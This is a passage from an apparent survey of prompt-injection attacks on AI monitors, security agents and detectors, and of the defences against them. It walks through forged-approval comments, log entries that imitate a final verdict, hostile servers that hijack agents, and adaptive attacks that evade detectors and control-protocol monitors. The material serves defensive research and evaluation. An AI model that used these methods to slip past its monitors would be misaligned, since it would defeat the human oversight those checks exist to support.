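A shift in willingness to flag code does not explain everything, however. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) studied reviewers that receive notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. They used 916 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions in C and C++, and 11 model configurations from four vendors. Some notes were false assurances that a missing safety check was present, and others were false warnings that a check in the repaired code was missing. Liu and Gao compared both with true notes about the same operations, so the presence of a note alone could not account for the difference.

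False assurances reduced the detection of real vulnerabilities by 11 points for one model, and by 13 to 19 points for four of seven others in a later test. False warnings never significantly reduced accuracy and often improved it. Liu and Gao explain that a warning prompts the model to look for the security check in the code, which it then finds, while an assurance gives it no reason to look. In their written answers, the models also disputed false warnings far more often than false assurances.

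In these experiments, a false "all clear" did more damage than a false alarm, which matters for any monitor that receives reports from other tools. Operators tend to worry about false alarms because those annoy people. They also can't count on a better prompt to fix the problem. The most successful wording in Liu and Gao's first tests raised accuracy by 18 points, but the gain disappeared on new data. Having the model check each claim in a separate call worked better, recovering 12 points for one model in a test planned in advance. For a second model, the gain was half as large and not statistically significant.

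The notes appeared to come from the operator's own tool, which may explain why they were more persuasive than Thornton's comments. But the experiments also differed in other ways, including the programming languages and the difficulty of the code. Location cannot be the whole explanation either, because ALIBI, another study that Liu and Gao describe, did use false claims in code comments to evade AI detectors.

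### Logs, phishing pages and hostile servers

Security teams also use models to sort through logs, the records computers keep of network traffic and other events. An attacker can write part of a log by sending a request, because the log stores the address and other details the attacker chose. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on synthetic logs, with 120 malicious entries in each condition.

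When the model classified entries, direct orders to call an entry benign never worked. False claims that someone in authority had approved the entry succeeded 68% of the time with a basic prompt. Marking the fields as untrusted data reduced this to 15%. The rate was 33% when the researchers also forced the answer into a permitted form, so restricting a monitor to permitted verdicts does not ensure that they are correct.

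Summaries were more vulnerable. Text that imitated the end of the log and a final verdict succeeded in 96% of cases with the basic prompt, usually because the model left the attack out of the summary or played it down. The summaries rarely stated outright that the entry was benign, so software that searched for such a statement would have missed nearly all of these failures. Monitors that audit agents and write reports for people may have the same weakness.

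GPT-4o-mini is an old and small model, so the rates are a poor guide to current models. Such evidence ages quickly. Pandey and Bhujang built a simulator from earlier published results, and it predicted that direct orders would succeed 92% of the time, but the actual rate was zero.

Phishing detectors face a similar problem because the attacker writes the whole page that the detector reads. *Clouding the Mirror* (2026) reports that prompt injection still worked on leading models in controlled tests and on real phishing sites.

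An agent that investigates a hostile server can run commands, so an injection can do more than corrupt its verdict. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, tested whether servers could take control of the security agents examining them. They tried 14 attack variants ten times each against agents built with one open-source framework. Without protection, 128 of the 140 attempts (91.4%) succeeded. With the researchers' own safeguards in place, none did. The safeguards were tested on the same 14 variants, so the result doesn't show whether they would stop an attacker who adapted to them.

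None of these experiments had a model review the work of another AI agent. *Adaptive Attacks on Trusted Monitors Subvert AI Control Protocols*, by Terekhov, Panfilov and colleagues, reports that injected text has also misled a diverse range of monitors that review other agents' work.

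## How injected text is detected

An operator can use a detector to find injected text before the monitor reads it. Some detectors examine only the text, while others also examine the user's request or the agent's proposed action. If the detector finds an injection, the operator's software can remove the text, stop the agent or alert a person. Detectors are popular partly because an operator can add one without changing the agent or the monitor.

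### Pattern rules and trained classifiers

The simplest detector compares the text with a list of patterns and flags any match. The patterns are usually regular expressions, which are formulas that describe sets of character strings. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) uses 26 such patterns as the baseline for its experiments. The check takes very little compute, and anyone can see which pattern caused an alarm. But an attacker can evade the patterns by rewording or translating a phrase, and a forged approval may contain no suspicious phrase. Patterns work best on text with a fixed form, such as imitations of the labels that mark a system message.

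A trained classifier is a small model that has learned from examples labeled as injected or harmless. It gives the text a score between 0 and 1, and the software flags the text if the score reaches a threshold, usually 0.5. Meta's Prompt Guard and the academic detector PIGuard work this way. Most such classifiers have fewer than 600 million parameters, so a check is quick and takes little compute.

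Many detectors read only about 512 tokens at a time, so an operator has to cut off longer documents or check them in segments. The more segments a harmless document has, the more likely it is to cause a false alarm. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless segments and its errors are independent, it will flag about 40% of harmless documents that have 50 segments. The same arithmetic applies to an agent that reads 50 tool outputs during a task.

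### Known-answer checks

A known-answer check uses a model's weakness to reveal an attack. The software invents a secret key, *k*, and gives a language model *g* the instruction s to repeat the key and ignore the text that follows. It then adds the suspect text x. With ⊕ again meaning that two texts are joined, the rule is:

flag x if g(s ⊕ x) does not contain k.

If the model fails to repeat the key, something in the text has presumably interfered with that task. The check requires one extra call to a language model, with a very short answer.

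For this to work, the model has to be easy to distract. DataSentinel therefore trains it through a game between an attacker and the detector. In outline, the training looks for

min over g of [ max over attacks a of missed(g, a) + false alarms(g) ].

The attacker's side searches for injections that take over the target application but leave the secret key intact. The detector's side then adjusts *g* so that these injections disrupt its answer while harmless text still does not.

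A false claim about who approved a change is unlikely to make the model omit the key, so this method should be a poor defence against plausible lies. It may also flag harmless text that contains instructions, such as a program's installation guide.

MELON, a related method, runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a neutral request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent still makes one of the same tool calls, the call probably came from the tools' outputs rather than from the user. Running the agent twice takes much more computation, and a monitor without tools would have no tool calls to compare.

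### Prompted models and internal signals

An operator can also ask a general-purpose language model whether a text contains an injection. PromptArmor does this and removes the injected text it finds. A prompted model needs no special training, and it can take the user's request into account, which helps to distinguish instructions the user wanted the agent to follow from an outsider's. However, this method requires a call to a much larger model than a typical classifier, and the result depends on how the operator words the question.

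Other detectors examine what happens inside a model as it reads. Attention Tracker measures how much of the model's attention goes to its original instruction and flags the input if that amount drops too far. TaskTracker compares the model's internal activations before and after it reads the outside text, and a simple classifier decides whether the difference looks like a change of task. Anthropic's coding product also uses a probe on its agent's inputs. These methods add little computation if the operator is already running the model, but they require access to its internals, which customers of a commercial model usually lack. They can also miss an injection that succeeds without drawing attention away from the task.

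### AgentWatcher

*AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) combines attention with a prompted model, and is meant to handle long inputs and give a reason for each alarm. It runs when an agent is about to act and takes as input the user's task, the outside text the agent has read so far and the proposed action.

It first looks for the text that led to the action. A language model reads all three inputs once, and the software records how much attention the action's tokens pay to each token of the outside text. If aᵢ is the average attention on token i, each run of *w* neighbouring tokens gets the score

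S(i) = (1/w) Σ aᵢ₊ₖ, summed from k = 0 to w − 1.

The software finds the run of *w* tokens (10 by default) with the highest score and keeps it, along with the 150 tokens before it and the 50 after. It repeats this until it has three passages that don't overlap, which reduces a long history to 630 tokens.

A small language model then reads these passages, a summary of the task, the action and a list of rules. Under one rule, text posing as a system message counts as an injection, and another exempts instructions that the agent needs for its task. The model writes a short explanation, answers yes or no and, if the answer is yes, copies out the injected text. Wang and colleagues trained it on 20,000 examples, half of which contained injections. For that half, the reward depended on how closely the copied text matched the real injection, so a "yes" with the wrong text received no reward.

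The main test used AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an assistant with tools for office work, banking and travel. Without a detector, two kinds of attack each succeeded 22% of the time. With AgentWatcher, they succeeded 1% and 0% of the time, and the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack fell only from 73% to 71%. Wang and colleagues did not set the rival detectors to a common false-positive rate, so AgentWatcher can be compared fairly only with detectors that reduced task completion about as little. The agent completed 73% of its tasks with either PromptArmor or GPT-OSS-Safeguard, an OpenAI model that applies written policies. The attacks succeeded 14% and 15% of the time with PromptArmor, and 7% and 5% of the time with GPT-OSS-Safeguard.

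The low rate of successful attacks seems to come mostly from the rules and the reasoning. When Wang and colleagues skipped the search for relevant passages and gave the second model everything, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded just as rarely. An untrained version of the second model did almost as well. The search mattered more on a code-completion dataset, where it reduced the success rate of one kind of attack from 10% to 3%.

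Each check took 8.2 seconds, so Wang and colleagues suggest running the detector only before risky actions. The detector also raises false alarms that are hard to eliminate. In one test, the user wanted to buy a pencil set, and the detector flagged an email in which a colleague asked the user to buy a light bulb through the colleague's own account and included a password. Wang and colleagues count this as a mistake because the email was harmless, but a careful person might also have hesitated over the password. Another of their rules reduces such alarms by exempting text from any source the user has named, which leaves the user exposed if an attacker has taken over that source.

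AgentWatcher also covers models whose only action is a final answer, so an operator could in principle use it to find the text that led a monitor to answer "allow". Wang and colleagues did not test it on monitors.

### Detectors compared on the same data

A detector can catch more attacks by flagging more text, so detection rates are comparable only at the same false-positive rate. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen detectors and two prompted models on the same data, setting each one's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the harmless items.

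Two datasets came from simulated agents, the assistant in the AgentDojo benchmark and the customer-service agents in τ-bench. Liu replayed the correct tool calls for each task without running a language model, so the outputs were certain to be harmless. Liu then planted published attacks, replayed the calls and labelled any output that changed as injected. A third benchmark, BIPIA, contains attacks placed in emails, tables and answers to programming questions.

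The table's two middle columns show false alarms on AgentDojo at each detector's default threshold. The last three show the share of injections detected at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Detector | Harmless outputs flagged | Tasks blocked | Detected, AgentDojo | Detected, τ-bench | Detected, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9% | 53.6% | 9.5% | 2.9% | 36.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
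| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Prompted Llama-3.1-8B | not reported | not reported | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

PIGuard was the best detector on BIPIA but one of the worst on AgentDojo. At its default threshold, it caught about 74% of the AgentDojo injections but also flagged 20% of the harmless outputs. One false alarm, a message confirming a password update, received the maximum score of 1.00. Raising the threshold enough to remove most of the false alarms also removed nearly all the detections.

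Liu attributes PIGuard's success on BIPIA to its training data, which included 1,116 BIPIA inputs. The attacks in Liu's test were not among them, but they came from the same generator and appeared in the same kinds of document. PIGuard had also trained on 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, though only as short prompts. It detected 52.1% of the outputs containing those 53 attacks and 55.8% of the outputs containing the other nine. Nine attacks are too few for a precise comparison, but the results give no sign that training on an attack's wording helped. Horizon-Labs, which did best on both agent benchmarks, had trained on inputs that resembled tool outputs, and Liu found none of the benchmarks' attacks in the training sources examined.

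Long documents changed the ranking again. *LongPIBench* (2026) tested nine detectors on tasks that include reviewing papers, screening résumés and summarising emails. On those three tasks, two detectors flagged every document, harmless or not, and two flagged none. The untrained known-answer check was one of the two that flagged everything, perhaps because a model given a long document can fail to repeat the secret key even if the document contains no attack. Prompt Guard 2 rarely flagged harmless tool outputs in Liu's tests, but here it flagged 75% of harmless papers and 95% of harmless emails. Prompt Guard 1 rarely flagged harmless documents here but missed 62% of the attacks on paper review and 98% of those on email summaries.

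An operator would therefore have to test a detector on the transcripts, code or emails that the monitor reads, because neither its reputation nor even a good result on a different kind of input reliably shows how well it will work on them.

One group of BIPIA attacks tries to change how a model answers the user's own question, which is also what an attacker wants to do to a monitor. In Liu's tests, a prompted Qwen model caught 1% of these attacks, whereas a small classifier called Sheltron caught 87%. Liu had asked the Qwen model whether the text tried to make the assistant do something the user hadn't asked for, and acknowledges that a different question might have worked better. An operator who uses a prompted model to protect a monitor should ask it explicitly whether the text tries to influence the monitor's verdict.

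### Hostile text and harmful actions

Detecting injected text, even perfectly, doesn't show whether the agent obeyed it. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) presents a benchmark of about 6,200 transcripts, of which 2,828 concern prompt injection. For these, a language model wrote continuations of AgentDojo runs in which the agent had just read hostile text. In some the agent obeys and finishes the user's task, in others it obeys and abandons the task, and in the rest it refuses and carries on with the task. The benchmark counts a transcript as harmful only if the agent obeys.

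One monitor read the whole transcript and judged the intent behind the tasks in it, with an AUC of 0.52. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful run receives a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. When Pramod and colleagues had the same model read the same transcript but judge only the agent's latest action, the AUC rose to 0.985. This version caught 99.7% of the harmful runs at a false-positive rate of at most 10%.

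Every run contained the hostile text, including the runs in which the agent refused, so a perfect detector of injected text would have scored 0.5. The first monitor's score of 0.52 therefore does not mean that it overlooked the text. In practice, though, it would have stopped many agents that were behaving well. Even at its highest usable threshold, it flagged 63% of the runs in which the agent refused.

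These results support judging the action when a monitor approves commands, but they are less useful for a monitor that screens email, because there may be no action to judge yet. All the injections used a single attack template, and nobody revised them to deceive the monitors. Smaller monitors also did worse in one family of models, where the AUC for judging actions fell from 0.98 with 27 billion parameters to 0.81 with 2 billion.

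### What an alarm is worth when attacks are rare

Suppose 1 document in 10,000 is malicious, and a detector catches 99% of malicious documents (its recall) but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million documents, it flags 99 of the 100 malicious ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 99 of its 10,098 alarms, or about 1%, are correct.

In general, if π is the share of documents that are malicious, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are right, called precision, is

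precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

The same detector would have a precision of 99% on a benchmark where half the documents are malicious, so Pramod and colleagues do not use measures that depend on precision. Studies of real content, such as Google's survey of the web, can help an operator replace the assumed rate of 1 in 10,000 with a better estimate.

Half the alarms in this example would be right only if the false-positive rate were about 0.01%, a hundredth of the rate at which Liu compared detectors. Few published tests are large enough to demonstrate a rate that low. If a detector raises no false alarms on n independent harmless items, its true false-positive rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Horizon-Labs flagged none of AgentDojo's 339 harmless outputs, so its true rate could still be almost 0.9%. Demonstrating a rate of 0.01% would take about 30,000 harmless items with no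 false alarms.

A precision of 1% may still be acceptable if alarms are quick to check. At 8.2 seconds per document, AgentWatcher would need about 95 days on one processor to check a million documents, but only 23 hours to check the 10,098 that a faster detector had flagged. If AgentWatcher had the same error rates as the first detector and its errors were independent, about 98 malicious and 100 harmless documents would remain, so about half the alarms would be correct. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, since an article about prompt injection may well trigger both detectors.

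### Why writing about attacks causes false alarms

A classifier trained on real attacks may also flag harmless text that contains them, such as a security article that quotes an attack in full or a program's test files that include dozens. The classifier has learned to associate certain words and phrases with attacks, and an author discussing an attack uses the same words. The classifier has to use the surrounding text to tell the two apart, and a short segment may not include enough of it.

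NotInject is a set of 339 harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Granite, a model that screens text for safety, wrongly flagged 2 of the 113 prompts with one such word (1.77%) and 12 of the 113 with three (10.62%). LLaDA-Guard, another model in the same test, flagged none. Such words therefore don't have to cause false alarms, although NotInject is small and well known to developers by now.

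Raising a detector's threshold is often a poor fix for false alarms. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tested detectors on harmless text about security and similar subjects. Two models fine-tuned to detect injections wrongly flagged 38% and 47% of it, compared with 15% and 18% for Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3, which caught far fewer attacks. About a third of the harmless items the fine-tuned models flagged scored above 0.9. A threshold high enough to clear those items would also let many real attacks through.

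Formatting can have a similar effect. In Liu's tests, PIGuard flagged 24.6% of harmless GitHub project descriptions. After Liu removed the tables, badges and links, PIGuard flagged 5.6%. Operators can easily make such changes, but on AgentDojo, PIGuard detected only 3% of injections at a 1% false-positive rate after a similar formatting change.

A quoted attack can still affect a monitor, because the monitor has to read it and may not treat it as a quotation, even if its author meant no harm. If an operator exempts a project's test files to reduce false alarms, attackers can put text in those files that the detector won't check. It would be safer to exempt only individual files that a person has read, and to check them again whenever they change.

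### Static and adaptive tests

Liu's detection rates come from attacks that other researchers had already published, and Liu describes them as upper bounds. A static test estimates the average success of attacks from a fixed collection, D. A determined attacker doesn't pick from that collection at random, but looks for whatever works best. If p(a) is the probability that attack a succeeds, then

max p(a) ≥ average of p(a) over D,

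where the maximum covers every attack available to the attacker, including those in D. The difference can be very large, because a detector may stop everything in the collection and still miss something outside it. Developers also often train their detectors on published attacks, which lowers the average on the right without necessarily changing the maximum.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) measured this difference for 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Three relied on prompts, three on training the model, four on separate detectors and two on secret information, as DataSentinel does. The attackers repeatedly proposed a text, observed the result, kept the best attempts and revised them. Software did this in some tests, and in others more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes.

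The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, although the original papers had mostly reported rates near zero. AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded 2% of the time against one model trained to resist injection, while adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time. DataSentinel's developers had tested it against adaptive attacks and reported hardly any misses, but Nasr and colleagues evaded it every time.

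The results for detectors protecting an agent built on Gemini-2.5 Pro show what each detector prevented and its drawbacks. The software attacker made up to 800 attempts per scenario. The last column gives the median number of attempts before the first success, excluding scenarios where the attacker never succeeded.

| Detector | Tasks completed without an attack | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success | Median attempts |
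|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| Prompt Guard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor (Google) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |

PIGuard was the most resistant, but it prevented the agent from completing almost half of the tasks the agent could otherwise do. Nasr and colleagues doubt that it would remain resistant if an operator reduced its false alarms to an acceptable level. Prompt Guard hardly interfered with the agent's work, but it barely reduced even the static attacks.

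Wang and colleagues report quite different figures for the same benchmark. In their test, PIGuard reduced the share of tasks completed only from 73% to 71%, while Prompt Guard reduced it to 40%. They probably used a different version of Prompt Guard, because they cite the 2024 release, which blocked over half of the tasks in Liu's tests. The disagreement about PIGuard is harder to explain, but the agents' models differed, and the software may have handled flagged text differently.

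Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers generous conditions. The software attacker saw the detector's score as well as its verdict, which an outsider planting text on a web page would not normally see. They wanted to know whether the defences could be broken, not how much work it would take. They acknowledge that results from different benchmarks are not comparable. The models and detectors date from 2025 or earlier, so the 12 defences include neither AgentWatcher nor the detectors that did best in Liu's comparison.

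Those newer detectors have not yet passed a comparable test. Wang and colleagues tried six kinds of adaptive attack on AgentWatcher. The attacks succeeded 3% to 9% of the time, compared with 21% to 60% without a detector. But Wang and colleagues developed AgentWatcher, and they ran these tests on only one dataset of code-completion tasks. DataSentinel's history is a reason to wait for outsiders to repeat the tests, and Wang and colleagues say that resisting strong adaptive attacks remains very difficult.

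### Detectors also read hostile text

A detector built on a language model has the same basic weakness as the monitor it protects, because it too must read text that an attacker may have written. Marco Buono's 2022 example already addressed the detector as well as its target. Four of the six adaptive attacks on AgentWatcher also included text meant for the detector's model. Wang and colleagues attribute AgentWatcher's resistance to the markers they place around untrusted text, though such markers have given uneven protection in other experiments.

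A small classifier only outputs a score, so it can't obey an instruction to answer "no". It can still misclassify text that an attacker has tuned against it, as the results for Protect AI and Prompt Guard show. A second detector guarding the first would only give the attacker another model to fool. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still worked against several detectors combined.

The operator can at least limit the harm from a deceived detector by giving it no tools and letting it only add alarms. A successful attack on the detector then leaves the monitor no worse off than it would be without one. This no longer holds if the monitor also receives the detector's "all clear" as evidence. Liu and Gao's experiments with false assurances suggest that the monitor might then check less carefully, so it is safer to pass on only the alarms.

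### What detection still contributes

Nasr and colleagues still see some use for detectors, which they regard as easy to deploy and able to stop some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. Copying a published attack into a web page and never returning to revise it is much closer to the static test than to the adaptive one.

Detectors also force a determined attacker to make more attempts, though often not many more. In the table, the median number of attempts rises from 13 without a detector to between 20 and 46 with one. That is a small obstacle for software that can make 800 attempts, but it matters more to an attacker who gets only a few tries or has to wait days for an agent to visit a page. In the human contest, the share of successful submissions fell from 11.1% to 0.4% when MELON protected one Gemini model, but rose from 9.3% to 23.8% when Prompt Guard protected another. Participants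 differed in skill and effort, so these rates do not isolate the effect of the detector.

Failed attempts also help investigators. An attacker who needs 46 attempts to succeed against a live system fails 45 times first, and some of those failures may trigger alarms. At a false-positive rate of 1%, 46 harmless documents from one source would trigger fewer than one false alarm on average. Several alarms from the same source are therefore much stronger evidence of an attack than a single alarm, even when only 1% of all alarms are correct. Comparing alarms by source doesn't help if the attacker practises on a private copy of the system or spreads the attempts over many sources.

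To use alarms in this way, an operator has to keep the flagged text, its source and the action that followed. AgentWatcher helps by copying out the suspected injection, because a person can check a sentence much faster than a transcript.

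## Training and system design that reduce exposure

Adding a detector does not make the monitor itself harder to mislead. Developers can train the monitor's model to give less weight to instructions in the text it reviews, and operators can limit what the monitor reads and how much depends on its verdict.

### Training a model to rank its instructions

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) describes training GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank text by its source. The developer's system message ranks highest, followed by the user's messages, the model's own output and the output of tools. The model should follow a lower-ranking instruction only if it fits with the higher-ranking ones. For example, if a user asks a car sales bot to answer in Spanish, it should agree, but it should refuse to sell the user a car for a dollar.

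Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on lower-ranked instructions that either fit or conflicted with higher-ranked ones. For instructions that fit, they used a model to split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and placed the parts at different ranks. They then trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For instructions that conflicted, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked ones. They treated every instruction on a web page as conflicting.

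Resistance improved on all of Wallace and colleagues' main tests, by up to 63%, and by up to 34% on kinds of attack they had left out of the training. But the model also refused more harmless requests that resembled attacks. These results come from a model that is now very old, and Wallace and colleagues expected powerful attacks to keep working.

The strict rule for web pages suits monitors, which should treat nothing in a transcript as an instruction. The training method suits them less well, because a model trained to answer as if an injection were absent learns to overlook evidence of an attack. This may help explain why, in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's test, the model trained to resist injection reported fewer suspicious emails than the original model.

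Such training also makes correct labels more important. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that a model trained this way gives text more influence once software has put it under a privileged label. An operator who pastes a whole transcript into the user's message may therefore give a hostile web page more authority than it would have had as a tool's output. More ranks might help where many parties contribute text. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a method that uses five ranks and gives more severe violations greater weight during training.

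### Structured queries and preference optimisation

Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *StruQ*, tried to give language models something like the parameterised query that protects databases. The operator supplies the instruction and the data separately. Ordinary software joins them with separators made of reserved tokens and deletes anything in the data that would produce those tokens. It repeats the deletion until nothing changes, because one deletion can join the surrounding text into another reserved token. The model is trained on normal examples and on examples with an extra instruction in the data, which the correct response ignores.

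Both parts still reach the model as one sequence, so the separation depends on what the model has learned. In the original tests, StruQ reduced the success of handwritten attacks to 2% or less with little loss of usefulness. Machine-optimised attacks still succeeded 58% of the time against a Llama model, down from 97%.

SecAlign, by Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, changes what the training rewards. Let x be an input that contains an injection, y⁺ the response to the operator's instruction and y⁻ the response to the injected one. StruQ's training only makes y⁺ more likely. But a language model can write so many different responses that this does little to make y⁻ unlikely. SecAlign therefore trains on both, by minimising

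L = −log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] ).

π is the probability that the model in training gives a response, and π₀ is the same probability from a copy frozen before this training. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β, set to 0.1, scales the comparison with the frozen copy. At the start the two models agree, so both logarithms are zero and L is about 0.69. If training leaves y⁺ as likely as before but makes y⁻ 500 million times less likely, the expression in the large brackets rises to 2 and L falls to 0.13. Such large factors are normal because the probability of a long response is the product of the probabilities of its many tokens.

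SecAlign needs no human labelling because software builds the training examples. It takes a question with some data, inserts a second question from the same collection into the data, and uses the existing answer to the first question as y⁺ and the existing answer to the second as y⁻. The strongest optimised attacks succeeded 27% of the time against a Mistral model trained with StruQ and 1% of the time against one trained with SecAlign. For a Llama 3 model, the rates were 45% with StruQ and 8% with SecAlign.

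A monitor may gain less than a chatbot does from SecAlign's training against wrong answers. The SecAlign paper notes that when a model has few possible answers, encouraging the right one is almost the same as discouraging the wrong one. StruQ's simpler training, which only encourages the right answer, might therefore do nearly as well for a monitor that can return only "allow" or "block". The main tests also measured whether models obeyed an order to print a fixed phrase, so the scores don't show how a model trained with either method would handle a forged approval.

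Later attacks were much more successful. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) describes attacks that use knowledge of a model's architecture to break fine-tuned defences of this kind. Adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues also defeated a model trained to resist injection.

### System cards for current models

Developers have since added attacker models to training. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) presents a model that learns to find attacks through self-play and that OpenAI uses to train its other models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report on capabilities and risks published with that model, states that resistance to GPT-Red's indirect injections rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for Astra.

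The system card for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic published in July 2026, gives results for coding, computer use and browser use. The figures below are for the model with extended reasoning. The safeguards for coding and computer use were probes that inspect tool outputs. For browser use, Anthropic added a classifier that can block the agent's actions.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, model alone | Scenarios with a success, model alone | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios with a success, with safeguards |
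|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Browser use | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

In the coding row, fewer than 1 in 150 attempts succeeded, yet a persistent attacker broke a third of the scenarios, so the result depends heavily on whether attempts or scenarios are counted. That attacker had practised on earlier models, so one that practised on Opus 5 might do better. The zero for browser use is impressive, but with 129 scenarios tested, an attacker could still be able to break as many as 2.3% of similar scenarios.

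Comparing results between developers is harder. Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, runs public competitions to find indirect injections, and Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe one of them. Anthropic used 1,130 of the resulting attacks and reports that an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI used 1,810 attacks and reports 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. Sol's rate differs between the two sets, so the 2.0% and 8.5% figures don't show that Opus 5 is four times as resistant as Astra.

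A developer's own tests may rank models in the opposite order from outside tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's tests of the three versions of GPT-5.6, indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Gray Swan's attacks succeeded 20.0% of the time against Sol, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna. One possible reason is that OpenAI's tests use GPT-Red, the kind of attacker OpenAI also trains its models against.

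The newest independent figures come from Gray Swan's tracker. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which anyone can download. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. An operator who chooses a monitor's model by price alone could lose most of the resistance gained through the last two years of training.

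All these tests measured whether an agent obeyed hostile text, and none had a model judge another agent's work. They are good evidence that developers have made replacement commands less effective, but much weaker evidence about whether a monitor trying to do its job would believe a false claim.

### Design measures applied to one change

In the running example, a hostile web page has led the coding agent to add a line that will send users' passwords to an outside server. The agent has also copied in a comment claiming that the company's security team approved the connection. The table lists what an operator could do about this and what the monitor would still see when it reviews the submitted change.

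| Measure | What the monitor still sees | Families it addresses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking untrusted text | The whole change, with sources labelled | Replacement commands, imitated messages | Very little |
| Removing comments and metadata | The code alone | False claims, the agent's justifications, commands in comments | The stated purpose of the change |
| Typed fields | "Files changed: 2; new network addresses: 1; approval on record: no" | Most attacks that depend on wording | Anything that no field describes |
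| Separate reader and decision-maker | The developer's request and the reader's yes-or-no answers | Commands aimed at the decision-maker | Detail, and a second model call |
| Tracking data origins | The change, marked as derived from a web page | Commands and claims from outsiders | Flexibility in the agent's work |
| Fixed permission rules | Nothing, if a rule has already rejected the change | All, for the actions a rule covers | Legitimate exceptions |
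| Monitors on different models | The same change, for each monitor | Mainly machine-optimised text | Computing time, false alarms |
| Failing closed | The same change | Disruption | Delays |
| Escalation to people | The same change, which a person also sees | All, if the person has independent evidence | People's attention |

### Changing what the monitor reads

Marking is easy to add, but its results have been uneven. It helped greatly in Indeed's résumé tests and hardly at all in Li and colleagues' experiments. The results may differ because markers probably work best when the model has been trained to interpret them. In the StruQ experiments, attacks using inexact imitations of the separators succeeded up to 96% of the time against ordinary models, but at most 1% of the time against models trained on reserved separators. Microsoft uses a form of marking called spotlighting alongside separate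 detectors, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

In the example, marking would label the comment as the agent's work, although the claim in it came from the web page.

Removing comments deletes the forged approval and leaves the monitor with a line that sends passwords to an unknown server. But an attacker can also put text in variable names or error messages, which software can't remove without changing the program. Removing comments can also discard useful information, and one model in Thornton's tests detected fewer vulnerabilities without them. An operator could have the monitor review the code both with and without comments and accept the stricter verdict, though this would cause more false alarms.

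With typed fields, ordinary software computes facts about the change and gives the monitor only numbers or choices from a fixed list. Even an attacker who wrote the code cannot fit a persuasive message into a count of new network addresses. This design is closer to a parameterised query than StruQ is, because software enforces the format. But an attacker can still choose the text of an address or a file name, so the operator should pass on "new address: yes" rather than the address itself.

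The case for typed fields comes from this reasoning rather than from experiments on monitors. But if the hostile line weakened a password check instead of opening a connection, none of the fields in the table would reveal it. Typed fields therefore suit command approval, where there are often few important facts, better than code review.

### Separating the model that reads from the one that decides

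A model has to read a code change to establish some facts about it. An operator can have one model read the code and answer fixed questions, such as whether the change sends data outside the company. A second model then decides whether to approve the change based only on the developer's request and those answers, so a command in a code comment never reaches it.

The attacker can still try to make the first model answer "no". Pramod and colleagues distinguish control-flow injections, which give a model a different task, from data-flow injections, which feed it false information while it continues with the right task. Dividing the monitor keeps control-flow injections away from the decision but does not stop data-flow injections. They built a monitor this way but left it out of their main comparison, so its practical benefit remains unclear.

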